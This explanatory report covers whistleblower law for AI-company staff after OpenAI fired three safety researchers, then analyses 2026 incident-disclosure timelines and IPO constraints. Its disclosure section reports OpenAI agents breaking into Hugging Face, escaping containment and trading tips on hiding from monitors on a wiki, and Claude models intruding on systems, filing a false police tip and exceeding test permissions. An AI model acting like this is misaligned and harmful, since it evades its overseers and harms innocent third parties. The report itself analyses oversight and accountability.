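The published policies don't show how companies limit what their staff say and publish. Anthropic was the second major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, after OpenAI, according to AIWI, a group that works on AI whistleblowing. These policies mainly cover how to report a problem, which is different from posting a forecast on social media. OpenAI's policy refers staff to employee handbooks for the behaviour the company expects, and those may well contain rules on public speaking that outsiders can't see.

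Hubinger's case is good evidence that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic can give a number. He was also outspoken before Coxon's thread, so the tolerance was not new. But Amodei's own figure was higher, and punishing an employee for a lower one would have been awkward, even though the two men were estimating different things. Hubinger would also be hard to replace. A junior engineer has less protection, and might lose a promotion without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

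Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished the staff who spoke up in September, but three outspoken safety researchers lost their jobs soon afterwards, for reasons the company says were unrelated. An OpenAI employee who wants to publish an estimate could reasonably expect to be safe and still worry about what an investigator might find in her old messages. Staff at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have no clear public example to follow, so the sensible ones would ask a manager first, and the manager could say no without leaving a public record.

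## When does the law protect an employee who speaks out?

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had helped lead the programme that writes safety cases (documents that argue, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to use). Some members of Congress called them whistleblowers, but the researchers probably don't qualify under American law, even if everything they say is true.

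OpenAI has given few details. On 1 October a spokesperson said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). In a statement on 9 October, the company said they had "violated clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026), without naming the policies or the information.

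The researchers had published their side the day before, in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, maintain that they dealt with outsiders as their jobs required and by the norms of the time. The letter and their posts on X, which Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, summarised, give a different story for each of them:

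- Korbak said the company told him, aloud but never in writing, that the problem was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation while he worked on it.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can check it for signs of trouble, and some new designs could make that impossible. He says that board members and senior executives knew about these talks, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
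- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had permission to use the account for recruiting, and later asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking a story about a less monitorable model design to The Information, and pointed out that the article had damaged their own work. Their larger complaint was that the dismissals had left colleagues "afraid to speak". They argued that if OpenAI had treated the same conduct as normal a month earlier, nobody still at the company could tell what was allowed.

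Later in October, Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the company had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because people who care about privacy would also want them. They also delete messages that might have cleared the senders. OpenAI did have some reason to be nervous, since police had recently arrested a different employee, an engineer, for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

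Outsiders still don't know what the messages contained. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Both sides could be sincere if they disagree about which details are sensitive. For example, a description of a new model design with the numbers removed might seem harmless to a safety researcher but valuable to a competitor.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman to ask what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November, but it can't compel an answer. A lawsuit would be the most likely way to get the messages examined, but none by the researchers has come to light.

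### Who has to hear the warning?

American employers can usually dismiss staff for any reason that no law forbids. The First Amendment doesn't change this for private companies, because it restrains only the government. Someone who loses a job for speaking out therefore needs a specific law that covers both what they said and whom they told.

Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, thought the second requirement was the difficulty here. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a post in which he explained that whistleblowers in California are protected when they tell the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not when they tell "private third parties or the press". He knew of no law that protected disclosures to an outside AI safety organisation, and thought there "probably shouldn't be" one. He added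 that this didn't settle whether OpenAI had been right to dismiss the researchers, since nobody outside knew what they had shared.

There are good reasons for Bullock's view. A state attorney general can investigate a company, demand documents and take it to court. A private group has none of these powers, may owe the company no duty of secrecy, and could have links to a competitor. Anyone, including a foreign intelligence service, can start an organisation and say it works on AI safety. If the law protected disclosures to any such group, an employee could disclose information to almost anyone and be protected.

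The argument is weaker for evaluators to whom the company has already given access. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access after the Hugging Face break-in, presumably because they could understand what had happened better than most government officials. If an employee tells such an evaluator that the company left something out of its briefing, current law protects her no more than if she had given secrets to a stranger.

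### What does California protect?

In a hypothetical case, an engineer in San Francisco tests models for biological risk at a large AI company. One model gives her accurate instructions for growing a dangerous virus, and she reports the result. A month later the company publishes a safety report saying its tests found no such ability. She thinks releasing the model could lead to thousands of deaths.

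Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, covers employees in every industry. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of a law or regulation, but she doesn't have to be right. She may tell a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. She may also testify before a public body holding a hearing or inquiry. The company may not punish her for doing any of this, or because it thinks she is about to do it.

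This protection is limited for AI because the information must reveal a violation. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that Sayidali and colleagues discuss. The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

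California partly fixed this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

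- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as too high. But SB 53 also protects employees who report violations of the act itself, and this protection doesn't depend on a minimum number of deaths. The act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the engineer could report the company's safety report as a violation. It also requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If one of them promises in its framework to monitor every test and then doesn't, an employee can report that, even if nobody was harmed. One drawback is that employees have less to report when their company makes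 vaguer promises.

According to Casar's letter, which cites the New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. The employees told the right people, but the law would have protected them only if they reasonably believed that the poor monitoring broke a law, broke a promise in OpenAI's framework, or created a danger on the scale SB 53 requires. Few engineers could judge whether their concern met one of these conditions before deciding whether to speak to their boss.

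SB 53's whistleblower section also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The virus engineer qualifies, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably wouldn't have and would have had to rely on the general law. The section protects only reports made to California's attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, or other covered employees who can investigate the problem.

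Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. They must update whoever makes a report each month on the investigation, and share reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This should make it harder for one manager to suppress a complaint. These rules do less to hide who complained, because if only four people saw the virus result, the company can narrow the source to them.

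### Proving retaliation

A company that wants to punish a whistleblower rarely says so, and it can usually find some other rule the person has broken. California's rules of proof account for this. The employee has to show that the protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

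If a court accepted that some of Balesni's conversations with executives and board members about monitorability were protected disclosures, a breach of the rules on Signal wouldn't automatically defeat his claim. OpenAI would have to show that it would have dismissed someone who had sent the same messages but never raised a concern. Records of how it had treated other people who shared documents would be important evidence. But many employees agree in their contracts to take disputes to private arbitration, where the public may never see such records.

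The same question arises over Ryan Beiermeister, the safety executive mentioned in the previous section. OpenAI says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, which she denies. According to a press release from the campaign group Demand Progress, *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), the launch she had opposed was an "adult mode" for ChatGPT.

California's general law also doesn't stop an employer from acting against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets. But the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people from liability under trade secret law if they give a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The virus engineer would therefore be wise to see a lawyer first, and to hand over the test result without the model's design.

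### Investors and colleagues

Federal securities law protects a narrower kind of report. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, forbids anyone to impede a person from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as publicly traded ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards.

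Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company in 2024, according to *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI*. Senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii then asked Altman about employee agreements that might have stopped staff from reporting risks to regulators. The exit agreements described in the previous section were obvious candidates for a challenge under Rule 21F-17, because a promise never to criticise a company could make someone think they weren't allowed to contact the SEC.

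The engineer could use this route if her company had told investors that the model was safe, but not merely because the model was dangerous. She should also contact the SEC before she is dismissed. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law behind the rule, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Under the act, a whistleblower whose original information leads to more than $1 million in penalties can also receive between 10% and 30% of what the government collects.

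Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they belong to a union. Unlike most of the laws above, it can cover public statements. If twenty OpenAI researchers had jointly posted that the October dismissals made them afraid to do their jobs, the act would probably have protected them, because discipline is a working condition. The act doesn't protect supervisors or managers, so it would exclude many senior safety staff.

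The act gives much less protection to employees who speak out on behalf of the public. In a 2004 case, the board that enforces it ruled against nursing home staff who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they were acting for the residents and not for themselves. The same reasoning creates a problem for the 394 OpenAI employees who, according to Korbak and colleagues, signed the July 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier*. They would have to connect the pace of AI development to their own interests as workers. A labour board could well find that even the risk of their own deaths in an extinction is not a sufficient connection.

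California has an older and less discussed protection for opinions. Sections 1101 and 1102 of its Labor Code forbid employers to control their employees' political activities, and in 1979 the state's Supreme Court read "political activity" to include supporting a cause. An engineer who writes a newspaper column supporting a ban on larger models, using only public facts, may therefore have more protection than one who gives the same newspaper an alarming test result. It is unclear how a court would treat a column that attacks the engineer's own employer, since companies can expect some loyalty from their staff.

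### New York and Europe

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. From 1 January 2027, it will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it has no whistleblower protections of its own. Staff in New York rely instead on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers every industry. The new act will still help them, because it adds to the violations they can report.

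Section 740 is broader than California's general law. It protects an employee who reasonably believes that the employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the conduct is legal, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. It also protects former employees and independent contractors. An employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, unless an exception applies, such as an imminent and serious danger.

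Two engineers at the same company, one in San Francisco and one in New York, might both find that a model gives bad medical advice that could kill ten people, and that no law forbids its release. If each tells his state's attorney general, only the New York engineer is protected. In California, ten deaths are too few for SB 53 to apply, and the state's general whistleblower law requires a violation.

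In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Each member state puts the directive into its own law, so details vary. The directive covers employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants, as long as they have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They can report actual or likely violations, either inside the company or directly to a public authority. The employer has to prove that any punishment had another justification.

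The directive also sometimes protects people who go to the press. They can qualify if they first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within three months (or six in some cases). They can also qualify if they have reasonable grounds to think that the violation presents an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with it properly. An employee who believes that a model with dangerous biological abilities will be released next week might meet the second test. She would still need to connect the danger to the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks.

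### Four people the engineer could tell

The table shows whether the law would protect the engineer with the virus result from retaliation in each place she might work. For the EU, the answer applies if she reasonably believes the company has violated the AI Act.

| Who she tells | San Francisco | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A state attorney general, or the responsible EU authority | Yes | Yes, usually after trying the company first | Yes |
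| An outside evaluator | No | No | Usually no |
| A reporter | No | No | Only if she meets the conditions for going public |

Telling her manager is the easiest choice legally, and the manager may be able to fix the problem that day. In San Francisco the law protects her both because the result suggests a catastrophic risk and because the company may have made a false statement. It protects her even though reporting test results is part of her job. She should make the report in writing, because a manager who later dismisses her might not remember a conversation.

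If the company ignores the engineer, the attorney general is her best choice. SB 53 names California's attorney general as a recipient of such reports, and the office can demand the original test records. It may not have anyone who can judge whether the virus instructions would work, but it could hire an evaluator who can. Information that the engineer can't safely give to the evaluator herself could then reach the same people through the government.

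The outside evaluator might understand the result best and still be a bad choice for the employee to tell. If the company has assigned her to brief the evaluator, sharing the result is part of her job. But her employer's permission doesn't protect her legally, and the company can later argue that she exceeded it. Korbak says he was doing his job when he talked to METR, and he was still dismissed.

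The European directive protects reports made inside the company, reports to authorities and, under certain conditions, public disclosures. A confidential conversation with an independent expert does not normally count as any of these. In some circumstances, the engineer could therefore have more protection if she published the result than if she showed it privately to a specialist who could tell her whether she was wrong. The company could prevent this by naming the evaluator as one of its internal reporting channels, which the directive allows an outside organisation to run.

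A reporter can pressure the company faster than anyone else on the list, but can't order it to do anything and may publish details that help an attacker. An American engineer who wants public attention would do better to testify at a legislative hearing, where California's general law can protect her if her evidence reveals a violation.

### The bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI employees. It would cover reports of violations of law and of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Federal employees have had protection under a similar standard for decades, and courts haven't required them to wait for a catastrophe, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

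The bill would protect employees who report a danger internally or to the government, and they would need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists. It would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force these disputes into arbitration. That could matter as much as the broader definition of danger, because a public trial would produce the evidence that the OpenAI case lacks.

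In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. Congress has to pass the defence bill, so the proposal had a much better chance as an amendment than it had alone. On its own, it had to compete for attention with dozens of AI bills in both chambers, as Bullis (2026) reported in September in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also has a whistleblower section. There is no sign that any of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

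A different whistleblower bill, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, had got further by then. Newsroom America reported that it was on the House's list of business for 30 November. The bill could affect companies that sell AI models to the government, though it isn't specific to AI. Federal law already protects employees of government contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to certain officials, members of Congress or managers. An engineer whose company has a federal contract may therefore have more protection than she realises, particularly if the dangerous model is the one the government is buying.

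Grassley's bill would have done little for the three OpenAI researchers if the company dismissed them over conversations with METR or Greenblatt. The bill would broaden the dangers that employees can report, but it would not add private evaluators to the people they can report to. It would help with anything the researchers said to their own managers, which may be why OpenAI's real reason for dismissing them matters so much.

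### What do the companies promise?

A company can promise its staff more than the law requires. The published policies differ mainly in how closely they connect reporting to the dangers of AI:

- OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, which also contains the rules on leaks described earlier, lets staff report through several channels, including an anonymous hotline, and forbids retaliation.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2024 version, promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the company's own safety rules. A report about the executive in charge of those rules could go to the board. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.
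- xAI stated in its 2025 risk management framework that staff could tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". Taken literally, that would leave out many dangers that SB 53 covers, although a company's policy can't take away rights that the law gives.
- Google, Meta and Microsoft publish general codes of conduct with ways to report misconduct. These cover everything from bribery to harassment, and give an engineer little guidance on what to do about a worrying test result.

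Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement clauses goes furthest towards protecting public speech, but it covers criticism and not confidential evidence.

A written policy also reveals little about what happens to the people who use it. In 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked Altman how employees were using OpenAI's new safety hotline and how the company followed up on their reports. Every large developer could publish yearly figures on hotline use and what happened afterward without revealing secrets. If 40 people used the hotline and 12 of them left within a year, while only 4 of 40 comparable colleagues did, employees would have good reason to distrust it. A hotline that nobody used would be harder to interpret, since staff might have had no concerns or might have been afraid to call.

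The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A useful rule would specify the organisations, the kinds of information staff may share with each, and who can approve an exception and how quickly. If Korbak had had such a rule in writing when he began talking to METR, he could have checked each message against it before sending, and the people who later investigated him could have used the same rule to assess his messages.

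## How quickly do AI companies disclose safety incidents?

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that future models could escape human control, and in 2026 both had models break out of tests. A company can speak openly about this risk but be slow to disclose actual incidents. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* accused OpenAI of publishing categories of risk while withholding specific incidents. OpenAI had disclosed that its Astra model sometimes tries to evade oversight, but it had kept quiet about a breakout in May. Disclosing a model's general tendencies is safer for a company than disclosing an incident, because an incident may have a victim who can sue.

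### The 2026 record

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says the question most likely to matter after an incident is "Who knew, and when?" The table below answers this question for six cases. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, used a dormant German wiki as a message board, and misbehaved in ways that led the company to alert more than 100 organisations. Anthropic's Claude models got into a stranger's computer systems during a cybersecurity test, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and submitted visa applications to the State Department.

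| Incident | Happened | Company noticed | Told those affected | Told US government | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | Unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI: German wiki | 24 May–2 July | Probably by 22 June | Unknown | Unknown | 4 September, by outside researchers |
| OpenAI: alerts to over 100 organisations | Unknown | Unknown | By about 1 October | Unknown | About 1 October |
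| Anthropic: intrusion during a test | January | August | By 9 September | Unknown | 9 September |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 8 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 8 October | 9 October |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face, a timeline of the wiki by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), and Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. They give the following delays for the five cases with enough dates:

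| Incident | First act to noticing | Noticing to telling those affected | Noticing to publication | First act to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 2 days | 10 days |
| German wiki | Up to 29 days | Unknown | At least 74 days | 103 days |
| Intrusion during a test | 6 to 8 months | At most 39 days | 9 to 39 days | Over 7 months |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 11 days | 83 days |
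| First visa application | About 4 to 5 months | Under 3 weeks | Under 3 weeks | Over 4 months |

Except in the wiki incident, the companies took much longer to notice an incident than to report it. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip and another nine to tell the Philadelphia police, who called the delay in "detecting and reporting" it unacceptable. Better monitoring would have helped the police more than faster reporting.

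The eight-day figure for Hugging Face is generous to OpenAI, which had earlier signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other notes and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal server. The responders took the server offline and blocked the routes the agents had used, but testing resumed on 7 July and agents got out another way the next day. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. It says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet understand why the agents' messages to each other mattered.

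The public heard about the attack from its victim, Hugging Face. The company published an account on 16 July and told law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified itself five days later. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters sources who said OpenAI didn't know what had happened until it saw Hugging Face's post, which is consistent with OpenAI's own dates.

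Hugging Face also published details sooner than OpenAI. It had released an in-depth report by 29 July. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) contrasted that report with OpenAI's much shorter account. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement.

### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents began posting on the wiki on 24 May and made about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June. Fortune (2026) reported that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or systems tied to OpenAI. The company therefore probably knew about the activity by 22 June, when the edits fell to zero.

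OpenAI said nothing publicly until September. Outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found the wiki edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents, and took them to Reuters. An OpenAI spokesperson said the wiki wasn't related to Hugging Face and so wouldn't have belonged in a report on that incident. This is true, but OpenAI could have written a second report. The next day it acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). CTech reported that OpenAI also said no established standard governs what companies should disclose.

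Within days, other researchers had traced the same agents to more sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher (Fortune, 2026). About three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 organisations. According to Nolan, one case involved the Australian government, which OpenAI's agents had targeted for the second time.

Outsiders can't tell whether that list is complete, but an evaluator could estimate how many cases are missing with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose OpenAI's list has 100 organisations, and outside researchers independently find 20, of which 10 are on the list. OpenAI then seems to have found about half the cases, so the total would be around 200. The true number would probably be higher, because both searches find conspicuous cases most easily.

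### Was Anthropic "hiding the ball"?

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour: Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got data that was meant to require a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to bypass limits on one of its tools. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact. The State Department processed none of the 20 visa applications Claude submitted, and the police system marked its false tip as spam.

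Dario Amodei did not mention the incidents when he attended a gathering with President Trump on 29 September. Anthropic told federal officials about them on 8 October and published its report the following evening, a Friday. One official told Curi, "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic said in its defence that it briefed officials once its reviews were complete.

The complaint about the gathering is weaker than it sounds, at least for the police tip, because Anthropic had found the tip only the day before and Amodei may not have heard about it yet. The delay over the next nine days is harder to defend. The tip described someone seen near a murder scene and could have sent detectives after an innocent person, and Anthropic presumably didn't know that it had gone to spam. The company didn't need to finish reviewing what other forms Claude might have submitted before telling the police that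 this tip was false.

Anthropic also omitted the organisations' names, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Omitting the names makes sense for a server with a software flaw, but less sense for a public tip form. The police named themselves anyway, in a statement that CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported before Anthropic published its own report.

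### Reasons to wait

Anthropic's search in July is a good test of the argument that companies should check everything before they publish. After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, and on 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search was quick and missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found a fourth incident, which had occurred in January. They then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

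The Office of Representative Casar had pressed Anthropic on whether there were incidents beyond the first three, and there were. Still, the incomplete July report does not seem to have left anyone worse off. If Anthropic had waited for the full scan, the public would have learned of the first three break-ins about six weeks later. A company can publish what it knows and say that it is still looking.

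A second reason to delay disclosure is that attackers could use the same flaw. OpenAI's agents had exploited software made by JFrog, and OpenAI told JFrog about one flaw on 6 July, a day after finding the damage. Security researchers normally tell the maker privately and publish the details once a fix exists. That can justify withholding details of how an attack worked for weeks, but it doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim, who may need to change passwords that day.

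Companies should usually tell victims before they tell the public, and notifying more than 100 victims takes time. Some are harder to reach than others. A bank has a security team to call, but a teacher who runs a chemistry wiki may not have a public email address.

Companies are less likely to cite reputation than any other reason for delaying disclosure. Curi reported that regulators wondered whether AI companies release bad news on Friday nights to limit the damage or because their teams are inexperienced. The wiki incident is the best evidence that concern about reputation delays disclosure, because the other reasons explain little of the delay in that case. The agents had stopped by early July, there was no flaw to fix because anyone could edit the site, and a moderator had been deleting the posts since 2 June. But OpenAI's staff may not have recognised the edits as an incident, just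 as they had not recognised the agents' notes as one in May. Internal records would settle this if they showed whether anyone had proposed telling the public and who had rejected the proposal.

### What must companies report?

AI laws would have required few of these disclosures. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

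Most kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face incident might qualify. The wiki incident is less likely to, although the agents shared advice there on hiding from human monitors. The false police tip almost certainly doesn't. Incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027, so a company could comply with SB 53 without telling the public anything.

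New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours from January 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed and Meta refused to sign, turns this into deadlines for a first report:

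- Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- Ten days for a death
- Fifteen days for other serious harm

These deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI told Hugging Face one day after noticing the suspicious activity and told the public a day later, so a five-day limit would not have made OpenAI disclose sooner.

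Deadlines that start at discovery reward a company for not looking for incidents. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents. One searches all its logs, finds nine and reports them ten days later on average. The other barely searches, finds one and reports it within a day. The second company looks faster and more responsible, although it never tells the victims of its other nine incidents. A law could reduce this problem by requiring regular searches of test logs as well as prompt reports.

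The Super Intelligence Force, the Trump White House's task force on AI, responded to Anthropic's disclosure by saying that companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that the process was "not optional", Curi and her colleagues reported. It did not say what would happen to companies that failed to do so. "Immediately" is stricter than any of the deadlines above, but the requirement is hard to follow without a definition of an incident. For example, it is unclear whether a company would have to report a model for filling in a feedback form on a restaurant's real website. AI companies have asked for clearer rules, and Anthropic says it is working with the task force on them. Three federal agencies have also issued voluntary practices that cover reporting rogue agent incidents, according to SecurityWeek.

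### Who else can look?

Outside evaluators can find incidents that a company has missed, but in 2026 most needed the company's invitation. Critics thought METR and Redwood Research got too little time and access in their six days at OpenAI. Anthropic's agreement with METR was for eight weeks and could be extended. The search for transcripts to give METR had already exposed the fourth incident, which suggests that outside scrutiny can help even before the evaluators read anything.

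Outside evaluators with access to a company's systems may still not be free to publish what they find. METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 included a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found things that OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI also dismissed three researchers over contact with an outside group, which showed that the company, not the evaluators, decided what its staff could share.

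A government evaluator has more independence. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own account of tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had allowed and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published 80 days later, reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. AISI was also disclosing a weakness in its own methods, because it had deliberately given the model internet access, a practice it has since ended.

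Outside checks could spread to more companies through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a September agreement that advocated measures similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. But the accord relies on the companies to police themselves. ABC News reported that President Trump called it "morally binding", which does not make it enforceable in court.

Evaluators like METR mostly study how a model behaves, while an auditor would normally check whether a company follows its own procedures. For example, an auditor could compare the date an employee first saw a problem with the date the company says it noticed. All the incidents in the tables above come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and auditors at Google or Meta could find out whether these two had fewer incidents or just looked for them less. But if the companies choose the auditors, pay them and keep their reports private, the public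 may still not learn the answer.

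## How do share sales and competition law affect what companies say?

In September 2026 four customers sued Anthropic and three rivals over their public support for slowing AI down, and in November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Both events gave the company's lawyers reasons to worry about Dario Amodei's warnings, whether or not the warnings were true. Securities law, which protects investors, restricts publicity before a share sale but requires a company to disclose its risks. Competition law, which protects customers from rivals that act together, does not prohibit a warning, but it becomes a concern when a company proposes that everyone respond to the warning together.

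### Selling shares in three stages

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, called an S-1, with the SEC. Most of the S-1 is the prospectus, which describes the company to investors. During the quiet period around the offering, securities law restricts what the company may say. (Listed companies also call the weeks before they announce results a quiet period, but that silence is only a custom.) Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained* divides the legal quiet period into three phases, each with looser rules than the last.

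The Securities Act of 1933 forbids any offer of shares, spoken or written, before the public filing. "Offer" includes publicity that could stir up interest in the shares, and lawyers call a violation gun-jumping. The company may announce its plans in a bare notice, as Anthropic (2026) did on 1 June when it sent the SEC a confidential draft. It may also keep giving customers ordinary factual information. Another rule protects statements made more than 30 days before the filing, if they don't mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to stop them from spreading during those 30 days.

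Once the S-1 is public, the company may make spoken offers, but a written offer must be a prospectus or meet special conditions. A published interview can count as a written offer. The company must also wait at least 15 days after the public filing before starting its road show, where executives pitch the shares to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO* reported that Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October and set a price range 15 days later, on 10 November.

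The company can complete sales once the SEC declares the registration effective. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Dealers generally still have to give buyers a prospectus for the next 25 days, so many companies stay cautious about what they say during that time. A listed company also must not give favoured investors important news before everyone else.

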